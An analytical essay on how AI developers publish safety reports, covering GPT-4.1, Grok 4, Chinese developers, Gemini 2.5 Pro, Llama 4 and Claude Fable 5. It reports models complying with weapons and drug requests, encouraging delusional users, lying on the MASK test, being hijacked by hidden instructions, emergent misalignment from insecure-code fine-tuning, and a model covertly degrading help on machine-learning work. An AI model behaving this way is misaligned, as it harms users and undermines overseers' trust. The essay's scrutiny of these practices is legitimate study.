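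But this comparison covers only a model's capabilities. The danger also depends on how readily the model complies with harmful requests, and a weaker model may comply more readily. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported evidence of this in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to test each other's public models in early summer 2025, and each switched off some of its external safety filters for the tests. Anthropic's researchers had an AI agent play the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another AI model scored the replies, nearly always without being told which model had written them.

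GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o often helped with clearly harmful requests when the developer's instructions encouraged it, including requests for advice on making drugs and bombs, planning terrorist attacks and developing spyware. A simple direct request was usually enough. In a separate set of tests, GPT-4.1 described in detail how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. o3 was much more cautious in the main tests, but did no better than Anthropic's models in the separate set. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, warned that safeguards they did not test might block much of this misuse in practice. They exchanged results with OpenAI before publishing, which reduces the risk of a serious misunderstanding.

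Heidecke could reply that GPT-4o was just as compliant and that people had been using it for about a year. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that GPT-4.1 was unusually permissive, but a less convincing one about risk. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o and more willing to help with harmful requests than o3, so comparing it with GPT-4o only on willingness and with o3 only on ability does not show how risky the combination was. The combination probably still fell short of OpenAI's "High" threshold, given how far GPT-4.1 trailed the reasoning models in science, but this is an inference that OpenAI could have supported with a paragraph of test results.

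The evidence against Heidecke's position is stronger for harms below that threshold. All the models sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed to be delusional, and Bowman and colleagues found this especially common in GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 praised the courage of a user who was coming off antipsychotic medication and believed that people could put out street lights by walking under them. The model usually began by suggesting that such users seek help, then grew more encouraging over several turns, a pattern that a standard test of single harmful requests could easily miss.

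SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding problems, reported in April that GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to stray from a developer's instructions and permit misuse. Part of the difference came from reusing instructions written for GPT-4o, since the researchers got better results after rewriting them for the new model. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that the rewriting took his team four to five hours. He expected many businesses to upgrade from GPT-4o because OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor. A business without security specialists would probably keep its old instructions, and OpenAI could have warned against this in a safety report.

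Academic work offers OpenAI some support. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models on insecure computer code. They then asked eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, to test whether the training had made the models behave badly in general. Alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions, fell in all four, so the weakness is not unique to GPT-4.1.

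*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of the problem that is harder to detect. Models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless behaviour appeared well behaved in standard tests, but gave more bad answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. The effect grew with the share of insecure code. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all followed this pattern, which again suggests that GPT-4.1 was no worse than its predecessor. But customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, so they have reason to want a warning even about a weakness that many models share.

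### From "no new severe risk" to "no report"

Even if GPT-4.1 added no new severe risk, OpenAI's conclusion follows only if severe risk is the sole reason to publish a report, and the promises of 2023 and 2024 don't limit reports to that purpose. The White House list also includes a model's weaknesses, its suitable uses, and its effects on fairness and bias. A business choosing a model for customer service needs to know how often it invents facts, whether or not the model could help someone build a weapon.

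Exempting a model from reporting because it is not "frontier" can also be circular. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could pose severe risks to public safety". Under that definition, a developer has to assess a model's risks before it can decide whether the model is frontier. If the developer decides it is not and withholds the results for that reason, outsiders cannot check the decision.

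OpenAI can fairly answer that it can't report on every model. GPT-4.1 nano is a small, cheap model meant for tasks such as sorting text, and safety researchers have better uses for their time than writing 300 pages about it. This is a good argument for short reports on minor models. One document could have covered all three GPT-4.1 models, explained why OpenAI thought them safe, and listed what had changed since GPT-4o.

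### Capability, computing power and number of users

GPT-4.1 is a borderline case under the Seoul commitments, which cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The White House text includes the word "overall", but the Seoul definition does not. If matching the best models in one skill is enough, GPT-4.1 qualifies because of its record on long videos. If models are compared on general ability, it does not qualify, since it trailed OpenAI's own reasoning models and Google had already claimed the lead for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second reading seems more natural, because nearly every new model leads on some test. Even on the first reading, OpenAI probably kept its Seoul commitments, since they do not require a report for each release.

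A test based on capability measures what people are worried about, but its main difficulty is that developers usually choose the comparisons. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-4.1 compare it only with other OpenAI models, so they reveal little about how it ranks in the industry. The answer can also change quickly, as it did when OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, looks more objective. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* describes planned government requirements that would apply above 10²⁶ operations, and later laws use similar thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would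 need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the 10²⁶ threshold.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for GPT-4.1 because, as *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* notes, OpenAI disclosed neither the number of parameters nor the training data. A compute threshold also handles efficiency gains poorly. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a "large, compute-intensive model" and replaced it with GPT-4.1, which did similar work far more cheaply. A threshold might well have caught GPT-4.5 and missed its replacement. It works better as a first filter, which a company can apply before it has tested anything, than as the final test of which models need a report.

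A third approach would count users. OpenAI reached many more people with these models in May, when, according to McKay, GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for everyone on ChatGPT, including free users who had reached their limit on GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 mini therefore went to more people than the stronger GPT-4.1. Bowman and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for testing partly because they understood it to be among OpenAI's most widely used models. OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT for nine months, until 13 February 2026, and announced no change to the API when it removed the model.

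Counting users makes sense for everyday harms, such as spreading false information or encouraging delusions, because they add up across millions of conversations. It is a poor guide to catastrophic harms, since a few people using a very dangerous model could do more damage than millions using a harmless one. The number of users is also unknown on launch day, and only the developer can count them. Still, OpenAI could easily have predicted in May that a default ChatGPT model would have a very large audience.

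The two kinds of harm need different tests. Capability is the best guide to whether a developer should publish full dangerous-capability results, while expected use is a better guide for results on ordinary behaviour. On this approach, OpenAI could have covered severe risks in a paragraph comparing GPT-4.1 with o3, but it should have published a fuller account of how the model behaved with ordinary users.

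### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI published part of such an account, a web page called the *Safety evaluations hub*, on the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT. The hub lists several models' scores on four kinds of text-based test, which measure whether a model produces forbidden content, whether it resists jailbreaks, how often it states falsehoods, and whether it gives OpenAI's and the developer's instructions priority over the user's. OpenAI said it would update the scores over time, which is an advantage over system cards, because they describe a model only at launch.

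eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) lists GPT-4.1's results. The model scored 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding unsafe answers to forbidden requests and 0.96 against jailbreaks written by human testers. On StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, it scored only 0.23, below o3 and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI calculates this score from the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques for each request, so a low figure does not mean that the model usually gave in. It does mean that someone who looked up the best published techniques had a good chance of success.

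The high score offers limited reassurance. In its later system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its standard test for forbidden content had become "relatively saturated" and was no longer useful for detecting small changes. Two models can score close to perfect on such a test and still differ on harder cases. Heidecke based his claim of parity with GPT-4o on OpenAI's standard safety tests, so it may be accurate but not very informative.

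The hub also has no dangerous-capability results, the evidence most relevant to the dispute. OpenAI calls the scores a "subset" of its tests and says readers should consider them alongside its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also raised the problem that OpenAI runs the tests itself and chooses which results to share. The same is true of most system cards, but a card at least has room to explain the methods and the decision to release. Thirty days after GPT-4.1's first launch, the hub supplied useful scores for the model, but not the reasoning outsiders would need to judge them.

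### OpenAI's later reports on smaller upgrades

OpenAI handled GPT-5.1 differently. On 12 November 2025, the day of the launch, it published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a short supplement to the GPT-5 card. The company presented the two models as the next iteration of GPT-5 and said their safeguards were largely the same. It also reported what had changed, including some results that had worsened.

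GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and forbidden sexual content, and worse on prompts about self-harm that included images. Both models did slightly worse in tests of emotional reliance, which look for replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI still described their overall safety performance as comparable to the GPT-5 models'. Heidecke had made much the same general claim about GPT-4.1, but readers of the addendum could see which results had declined.

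The addendum covers severe risks in one paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as "High" risk for biological and chemical weapons and kept the matching safeguards. It also tested near-final versions for cyberattack and AI self-improvement risks and found no plausible chance that the models would reach the threshold. A similar paragraph about GPT-4.1 would have answered much of the criticism, although OpenAI had a stronger reason to publish one for GPT-5.1 because it already treated that model as high-risk.

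But OpenAI's 2026 reports cover more than high-risk models. OpenAI published a separate card for GPT-5.5 Instant. Its *Deployment safety* page lists other recent reports, including an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, an October 2026 update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and cards for an image generator and a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier is not a general-purpose model, so no reading of "frontier" would require a report on it. OpenAI seems in practice to have stopped using that word to decide which releases to document, though the list does not prove that every release gets a card. The company could also still skip a report, as it did for GPT-4.1 after publishing cards for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

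## Releasing with no report at all: Grok 4 and the limits of an industry norm

OpenAI justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card by saying it was not a frontier model. That argument would have been hard for xAI to make about Grok 4, which Elon Musk called "better than Ph.D. level" when he presented it on 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI published no safety report with the model. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company did not respond when *Fortune* asked whether a system card existed.

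xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Its two most prominent critics, both researchers at rival companies, appealed to something else. They said xAI had broken with what other leading developers normally did. Their criticism therefore depends on whether the industry really had such a norm.

### Missing documents and bad behaviour

The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok made antisemitic comments, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too eager to please", and xAI apologised, but no one mentioned the episode during the demonstration of Grok 4.

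In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai quotes posts on X by two critics. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch of Grok 4 "reckless" and a break with "industry best practices".

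Barak and Marks both criticised xAI for publishing no system card and no results from dangerous-capability evaluations. They also objected to Grok's behaviour. Barak wrote that it gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" amplified emotional dependence. Marks pointed out that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before giving opinions on political subjects.

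A system card might not have helped with the second complaint. The antisemitic comments came from an earlier version, so a card for Grok 4 would not have covered them. After the launch, xAI found related faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, for example, the model searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" joke. Thorough testing might have caught this, but xAI might still have left it out of a report. The card xAI eventually published includes a test of political bias, but it has no separate test of hateful output and does not mention the searches for Musk's views.

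The two complaints are more closely connected for chemical and biological weapons. Marks wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had done them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. He addressed Marks's claim that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release, but not the claim that it documented nothing.

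Marks's question about safeguards proved to be the important one. In August, xAI wrote that Grok 4's biology abilities significantly exceeded those of human experts, and that the company had therefore added filters against biological weapons requests. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, says the model had no meaningful guardrails when it came out in July. If he is right, the public used Grok 4 for several weeks without protections that xAI later considered necessary. A safety report at launch would have made their absence much harder to overlook.

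### The scandal and the critics' employers

The scandal almost certainly intensified the criticism. Al-Sibai presents both researchers' posts as reactions to it. Nolan notes that xAI had published no safety tests for previous versions of Grok either, so the omission was not new. GPT-4.1 also came out without a report, but it had no accompanying scandal and drew milder complaints.

But OpenAI had not presented GPT-4.1 as its strongest model, which could also explain the milder reaction. Google had no comparable scandal that spring, yet 60 parliamentarians objected to its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that a company could draw criticism without one. Grok's antisemitic comments probably explain the speed and harsh tone of the reaction to xAI more than they explain its substance.

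Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post about Grok because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". This assurance proves little, since someone with a commercial motive could say the same. The criticism deserves to be taken seriously more because anyone could check its central claim. xAI had published no card, and Hendrycks did not say otherwise.

The critics' employers matter more when judging their comparisons between companies. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months before Barak criticised xAI for the same omission. Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google "have issues", but argued that they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented their findings. This distinction is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but weaker for GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI published only a set of scores, a month after launch.

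Rival companies also have a legitimate interest in each other's reports. A developer that publishes unflattering results gives journalists and competitors something to use against it, so companies that publish want the others to take the same risk. Their motive is partly selfish, but the public benefits. Researchers at rival companies also know better than most outsiders which tests a developer can reasonably finish before a launch.

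### Whether the industry had a norm

An industry norm is a practice that most companies in an industry follow although no law requires it. It differs from a habit because companies expect one another to follow it, and those that don't face consequences such as a loss of reputation.

Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that customarily published system or model cards. These companies and OpenAI, the best-known developers, generally did so for their main models, but they were far less consistent about timing. The reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, for example, came late.

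Outside this small group of mostly American developers, the practice was inconsistent. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compiled a table of companies' published tests. The table, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), has "Not Mentioned" in several places where other developers have results. The next month, the institute concluded in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that companies below the top few remained "far behind on basic transparency".

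There is good evidence that companies in this group expected reports from one another. Barak and Marks said so publicly, and xAI had accepted part of the expectation in writing by signing the Seoul commitments. Even on the lenient reading, those commitments required xAI to report its models' limitations somewhere, and a launch event devoted to Grok 4's strengths would not meet that requirement.

xAI faced modest consequences for ignoring the norm. It received bad publicity and public criticism from its peers, but no regulator penalised it for the missing card. xAI published a card about six weeks after the launch. It is hard to say how much the critics contributed to this. xAI was already late with a new version of its risk framework, which it had promised within three months of a draft issued in February, and new European rules may have played a part.

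So a norm existed, but it was narrow. It required a leading developer to publish some safety findings about its main models, but did not specify when or in how much detail. Google and OpenAI could publish late or skip a lesser model and still claim to respect the norm. In July 2025, xAI could not claim this because it had published no safety findings.

### The first card and the risk framework

xAI dated its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) 20 August, 42 days after the demonstration. TIME nevertheless stated on 29 August that Grok 4 still had no safety report. The date printed on the card does not settle the matter, because xAI left it unchanged when it later edited the text. But AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* records that the edit took place on 21 or 22 August, and nobody outside xAI could have compared the two versions unless the first was already public. TIME's statement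 had been true for six weeks and was about a week out of date.

In the card, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful requests in its main tests, even when testers used jailbreaks. The rate was 14% on AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks step by step. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, against 22% for human experts. xAI concluded that the model posed a low overall risk with its safeguards in place. The card covers the versions available to customers in August, so it does not show how the July version would have scored.

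The accompanying Risk Management Framework sets two numerical limits. A model with dangerous capabilities should answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". To limit the risk of losing control of a model, xAI also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. In this test, a model answers a question when it has been given a reason to lie, then answers it again without that pressure. The first answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the second.

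Stein-Perlman objects mainly to the MASK limit. MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions favour lying. The limit is supposed to guard against a model that pursues its own aims and behaves well during tests so that its developer will release it, but such a model could pass MASK easily. He also thinks the 50% limit is far too high, especially since evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, for instance, lied in 63% of cases and answered honestly in only 14%.

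xAI deserves some credit for choosing a number at all, because outsiders can check whether a model meets it. But the limit does little work if a model can lie in almost half of the cases and still pass, and Stein-Perlman's point about hidden aims would hold even if xAI lowered it.

He was also sceptical of the refusal results. After xAI published the card, he asked Grok 4 for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, and it complied. About a week later, it refused. One request can't disprove an average over thousands, but this request was simple and obviously dangerous. He suggested that xAI's test set might contain only requests that openly state a harmful purpose. He wrote that xAI should have had people try to break its safeguards instead of relying on a fixed list of questions, though he regarded misuse as a smaller problem than misalignment.

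Before the edit of 21 or 22 August, xAI had written that UK AISI tested Grok 4 and largely confirmed the company's own findings. It had also written that the model without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models did. xAI removed the institute's name and the passage on weapons risk without announcing the change. It kept the claim that "third-party testing" showed Grok 4 to be weaker than human professionals at cyberattacks.

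The edit may have an innocent explanation, such as a confidentiality agreement, and Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not know what had happened. Still, xAI had promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, and the first version of the card did this quite well. After the edit, readers could tell that someone had tested the model's hacking ability, but not who, and the outside finding on weapons was gone.

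### xAI's reports after Grok 4

xAI continued to publish reports. It issued its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September, followed by cards for Grok 4.1 in November and Grok 4.20 in April 2026. The table compares three of them. The last test, AgentDojo, measures how often an attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads.

| Model | Date on card | Dishonesty on MASK | Successful hijacking on AgentDojo | Outside testing |
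|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | 2% | Mentioned, tester's name removed |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | 5% | Not mentioned |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | 33% | Mentioned, no tester named |

Grok 4.1 scored one percentage point below xAI's maximum allowed rate of dishonesty. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI also disclosed that it had presented its earlier refusal results as covering six languages when it had tested only the English prompts. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 Thinking answered 7% of harmful requests, while Grok 4 had answered almost none in English. xAI warned that the two figures are not directly comparable.

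The new card also made the framework's other limit, 1 in 20, easier to question. xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, but 20% when testers added text designed to trick it. The second figure is four times the limit, though the model itself could still refuse a request that got past the filter. Stein-Perlman had already complained that the framework did not specify whether the limit applied under attack.

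In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI judged that the model with its safeguards posed no significantly greater risk than earlier ones. The rise in hijacking from 2% to 33% makes that judgement look optimistic, although differences in the test conditions may explain part of it. xAI did not print the older hijacking results beside the new ones, so readers have to compare the cards themselves, which they can do only because xAI now publishes them. It did report that Grok 4.20 had become more vulnerable to developers' instructions that encourage misuse. It also noted that the model was already available in its apps, so the card does not show that xAI had begun to publish before release.

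By July 2026, xAI was also doing business as SpaceXAI, and its model cards had changed. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities. It covers coding and office work before cyberattacks and weapons. The biology section describes Grok 4.5's knowledge as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold.

The first version of the model card included a badly misleading comparison. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find and exploit software flaws, xAI listed Grok 4.5 at 80.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at zero. A footnote explained that Opus 4.8 had refused the tasks, so the zero reflected its safeguards rather than its ability. Six days later, in a revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), xAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, drawing on other developers' own reports, and added two models that scored higher than Grok 4.5.

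xAI dated its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) 12 August, the day it released the model. It revised that card five days later, this time with a list of changes that included corrected results for hacking, self-harm and dishonesty. This was a clear improvement on the silent edit of a year earlier.

Regular publication did not repair xAI's reputation. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade in July 2026, dropping it from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grade covers much more than safety reports. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute credited xAI and four other American companies with fuller safety frameworks but said these had "weak teeth".

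### Chinese developers and the SemiAnalysis count

Barak had included DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish, but a count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, suggests that publication was rare among Chinese developers. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch.

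SemiAnalysis applied a fairly strict definition, which required a figure or a substantive conclusion about, for example, harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company had tested its model did not count. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, which leaves 13 that presumably had statements too vague to qualify.

These percentages are easy to misread. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the total includes 116 research models and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in eight sizes and tested only the largest would score one out of eight, though few people would expect a full report on every size. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, which name and count their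 versions differently. It also stressed that a model with no result may still have been tested.

The count also has no American equivalent, so it can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 would all have failed its requirement for results at launch. There is a real difference in practice among major models, however. SemiAnalysis found that no large Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Leading American companies had done so for some of their models.

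In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave all the Chinese companies it assessed safety grades of D or D-minus, as Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported. But no single Chinese release seems to have caused a dispute about a missing report like the one over Grok 4. One likely reason is that most of the nine companies had not signed the Seoul commitments, though Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had. Critics therefore could not accuse DeepSeek or Alibaba, as they could xAI, of ignoring a standard they had endorsed.

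Chinese companies also answer to their government in ways American companies did not in 2025. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes rules that require developers to undergo a security evaluation and register with the internet regulator before offering a service to the public. CAICT, a state research institute, tests the models of companies that sign up and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These checks may reduce the demand for companies' own reports, but they are a poor substitute. The rules that ChinaTalk describes strictly limit political content, and SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. These rules do not require developers to assess a frontier model's dangerous capabilities or publish the results.

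Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, the files needed to run a model, so outsiders can test the models without waiting for a report. This may have led critics to focus on what the models do. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* recounts that the China Media Project, a research group, had little trouble getting DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model to explain how to make explosives and poisons. The article also cites a figure "buried in DeepSeek's technical papers" that put the jailbreaking rate of DeepSeek's model at up to three times that of comparable models. DeepSeek had published the kind of result that xAI withheld in July 2025, but in a place where few users would see it.

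## How much a report must say: thin model cards

In spring 2025, critics faulted Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, a complaint xAI later faced over Grok 4. Google published a model card in April, but critics said it contained too little, and they also found Meta's card for Llama 4 thin. The promises of 2023 and 2024 barely specify how much detail a report needs, so judging whether a card is too thin requires another standard.

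### Google's first card

Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a cover and seven numbered pages. TIME's count of eight pages is right if it includes the cover, and Kahn and Nolan's count of six is slightly low. The safety section starts partway down page five and fills about two pages. Before that, the card describes the training data and the efficiency of Google's chips, and gives a full-page table of twelve capability benchmarks, ten of which include scores for rival models.

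The safety section has five numerical results, all from automated tests. Three measure how often the model breaks Google's content rules in text, in several languages and in response to images. The other two measure the tone of its refusals and how well it follows instructions while staying safe. Google gives each result only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations in text, for instance, fell by 3.6 percentage points, which could mean a fall from 5% to 1.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

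The figures also changed a good deal within a month, when Google recalculated the results for the same March model in its May update, using new questions and a more accurate automatic scorer. The improvement shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8 on images and from 12.6 to 4.3 on following instructions, but grew from 3.6 to 7.0 on text. Google was right to fix its tests, but readers of the April card could not have known how rough the numbers were.

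The first card has very little on severe risks. Google lists evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, its rulebook for such risks, among the tests it ran, but gives no results from them. It also lists red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses, but does not say what they found. The card does not mention external testers. The main safety limitations it reports are that the model refuses too many harmless requests and can sound "preachy".

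Kahn and Nolan reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He particularly criticized the lack of results from red teaming, such as attempts to get instructions for biological weapons. Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project were also disappointed by how sparse the card was.

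Google denied breaking its commitments and said a fuller report would follow. In the card, it promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon", and it published those results twelve days later, so it probably never intended to withhold them permanently. The later publication does not resolve Bankston's complaint about the first card, which gave readers no information about the most serious risks.

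### Meta's Llama 4 card

Meta's card for Llama 4 was similar to Google's first card in length and detail, according to Kahn and Nolan, and AI safety experts criticised it too. Parts of it are quite precise. *Meta Transparency Report*, a score sheet from Stanford's research centre CRFM, quotes Meta's figures for the two Llama 4 models. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, using 7.38 million hours of processor time and causing an estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions.

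The Stanford scorers gave Meta no credit for disclosing its training compute because it reported processor hours instead of the number of operations. Outsiders can still roughly estimate that number. Scout uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so the usual rule of thumb gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the 10²⁶ threshold.

Meta was much less specific about dangerous capabilities. In a passage on red teaming quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' documents, Meta writes that it ran recurring exercises, consulted "subject-matter experts" and paid extra attention to three areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; child safety; and cyberattacks. The passage doesn't include the experts' names or the model's scores.

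This lack of detail arguably matters more for Llama 4 than for Gemini, because anyone can download Llama 4. Google can add a filter to Gemini after release. Meta offers its filters, such as Llama Guard, as separate tools, and Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, says that developers "should deploy" them. Someone planning an attack would leave them out, so the most useful test result would be how the model behaves without filters. Outsiders can run that test after release, but by then Meta cannot recall the downloaded copies.

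### What a reader should be able to do with a report

A minimum page count would be easy to enforce and just as easy to satisfy with padding. It makes more sense to judge a safety report by what an informed outsider can do with it. An adequate report lets that reader:

- see which risks the developer tested for;
- learn how it ran the tests and what it found;
- compare the findings with the developer's own risk thresholds;
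- find out who else checked the model.

A report can pass this test even if the reader disagrees with the decision to release, because the reader then has the evidence to argue. The table shows how Google's first card and the 9 May version do on the test, for severe risks only.

| | First card, 16 April 2025 | Updated card, 9 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Not listed | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deception |
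| Methods and results | None | Described for each risk, with scores for most tests |
| Google's own thresholds | Framework named, no findings | Critical levels defined, with a verdict on each |
| Outside testers | Not mentioned | Mentioned for weapons, without names or findings |

The first card fails on every count. The updated card is much better, as its cyberattack section shows. In one set of tests, the model must hack into a simulated server and retrieve hidden data. The model solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. The hard tasks are at about the level of an experienced security professional. A newer set covers four skills that a real attack requires: gathering information, building tools, using them and avoiding detection. The March model solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

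Google concluded that the model was still too weak at the hard tasks to reach either of its critical levels for cyberattacks. A reader can follow that reasoning and question it, for example by asking whether 4 out of 12 hard tasks is a low score.

The comparison with Google's thresholds is harder to check. Google sets one critical level at the point where a model cuts the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more, but it does not explain what test score would correspond to that. It also does not publish its lower alert thresholds, so readers learn that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the one for cyberattacks, but not by how much. Google's critical levels describe real dangers, but only Google can apply them. By contrast, the 50% limit on dishonesty in xAI's later framework is easy to check but probably measures the wrong thing.

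The updated card is also less certain in places than its summary suggests. Google marks the critical level for speeding up AI research as "not reached" in the summary table, but in the text it writes "Likely no" and says it has no dedicated test for that level. It relies instead on RE-Bench, a public set of seven research engineering tasks, and left out two that needed internet access. Google reports an average score of 0.73 on a scale set by a good human-written solution, but also says the model performs at roughly 10–30% of human expert level. These figures are hard to reconcile. Google recalculated the RE-Bench results for the May update and may have left an older sentence in place. Readers can spot such a problem only because Google published enough detail.

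The updated card is weakest on outside testing. Google writes that external testers examined weapons risks, but it reports "solely on internal evaluations". Google's own experts asked the model no open-ended questions about chemistry and left that subject to the external testers, so the only published evidence on chemical weapons is multiple-choice scores. The card doesn't name the testers either. Four months later, in August, Google told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and UK AISI, and it is hard to see why the card could not have named them too.

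### Why page counts mislead

TIME describes the April update as a 17-page document, and the 9 May version also has 17 numbered pages, about ten of which deal with severe risks. A summary table of about a page lists the four risk areas, the main scores and Google's verdict on each critical level. If Google had included that table in the first card, the card would still have looked thin, but it would have met most of Bankston's objection.

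A report can also be too long. Few customers will read the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 before choosing a model. A developer could disclose an unwelcome fact in such a report and reasonably expect most users to miss it. A good summary at the front reduces this problem if it includes the bad results.

A long report still helps people who never read it if someone else reads it closely, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026.

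### The hidden restrictions in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 would be less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, because it worried that AI might begin to improve itself faster than people could control. According to Futurism, the company disclosed in the system card that these restrictions would "not be visible to the user". Someone doing ordinary machine-learning work could therefore get worse help and assume that the model was just not very good.

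AI researchers were angry. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the model would "secretly degrade its IQ" when it judged a user's work interesting. Others compared the policy to shadowbanning, in which a platform restricts an account without telling its owner. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect thought the policy implied that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. A day after the launch, *Wired* reported that Anthropic would make the restrictions visible. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong trade-off".

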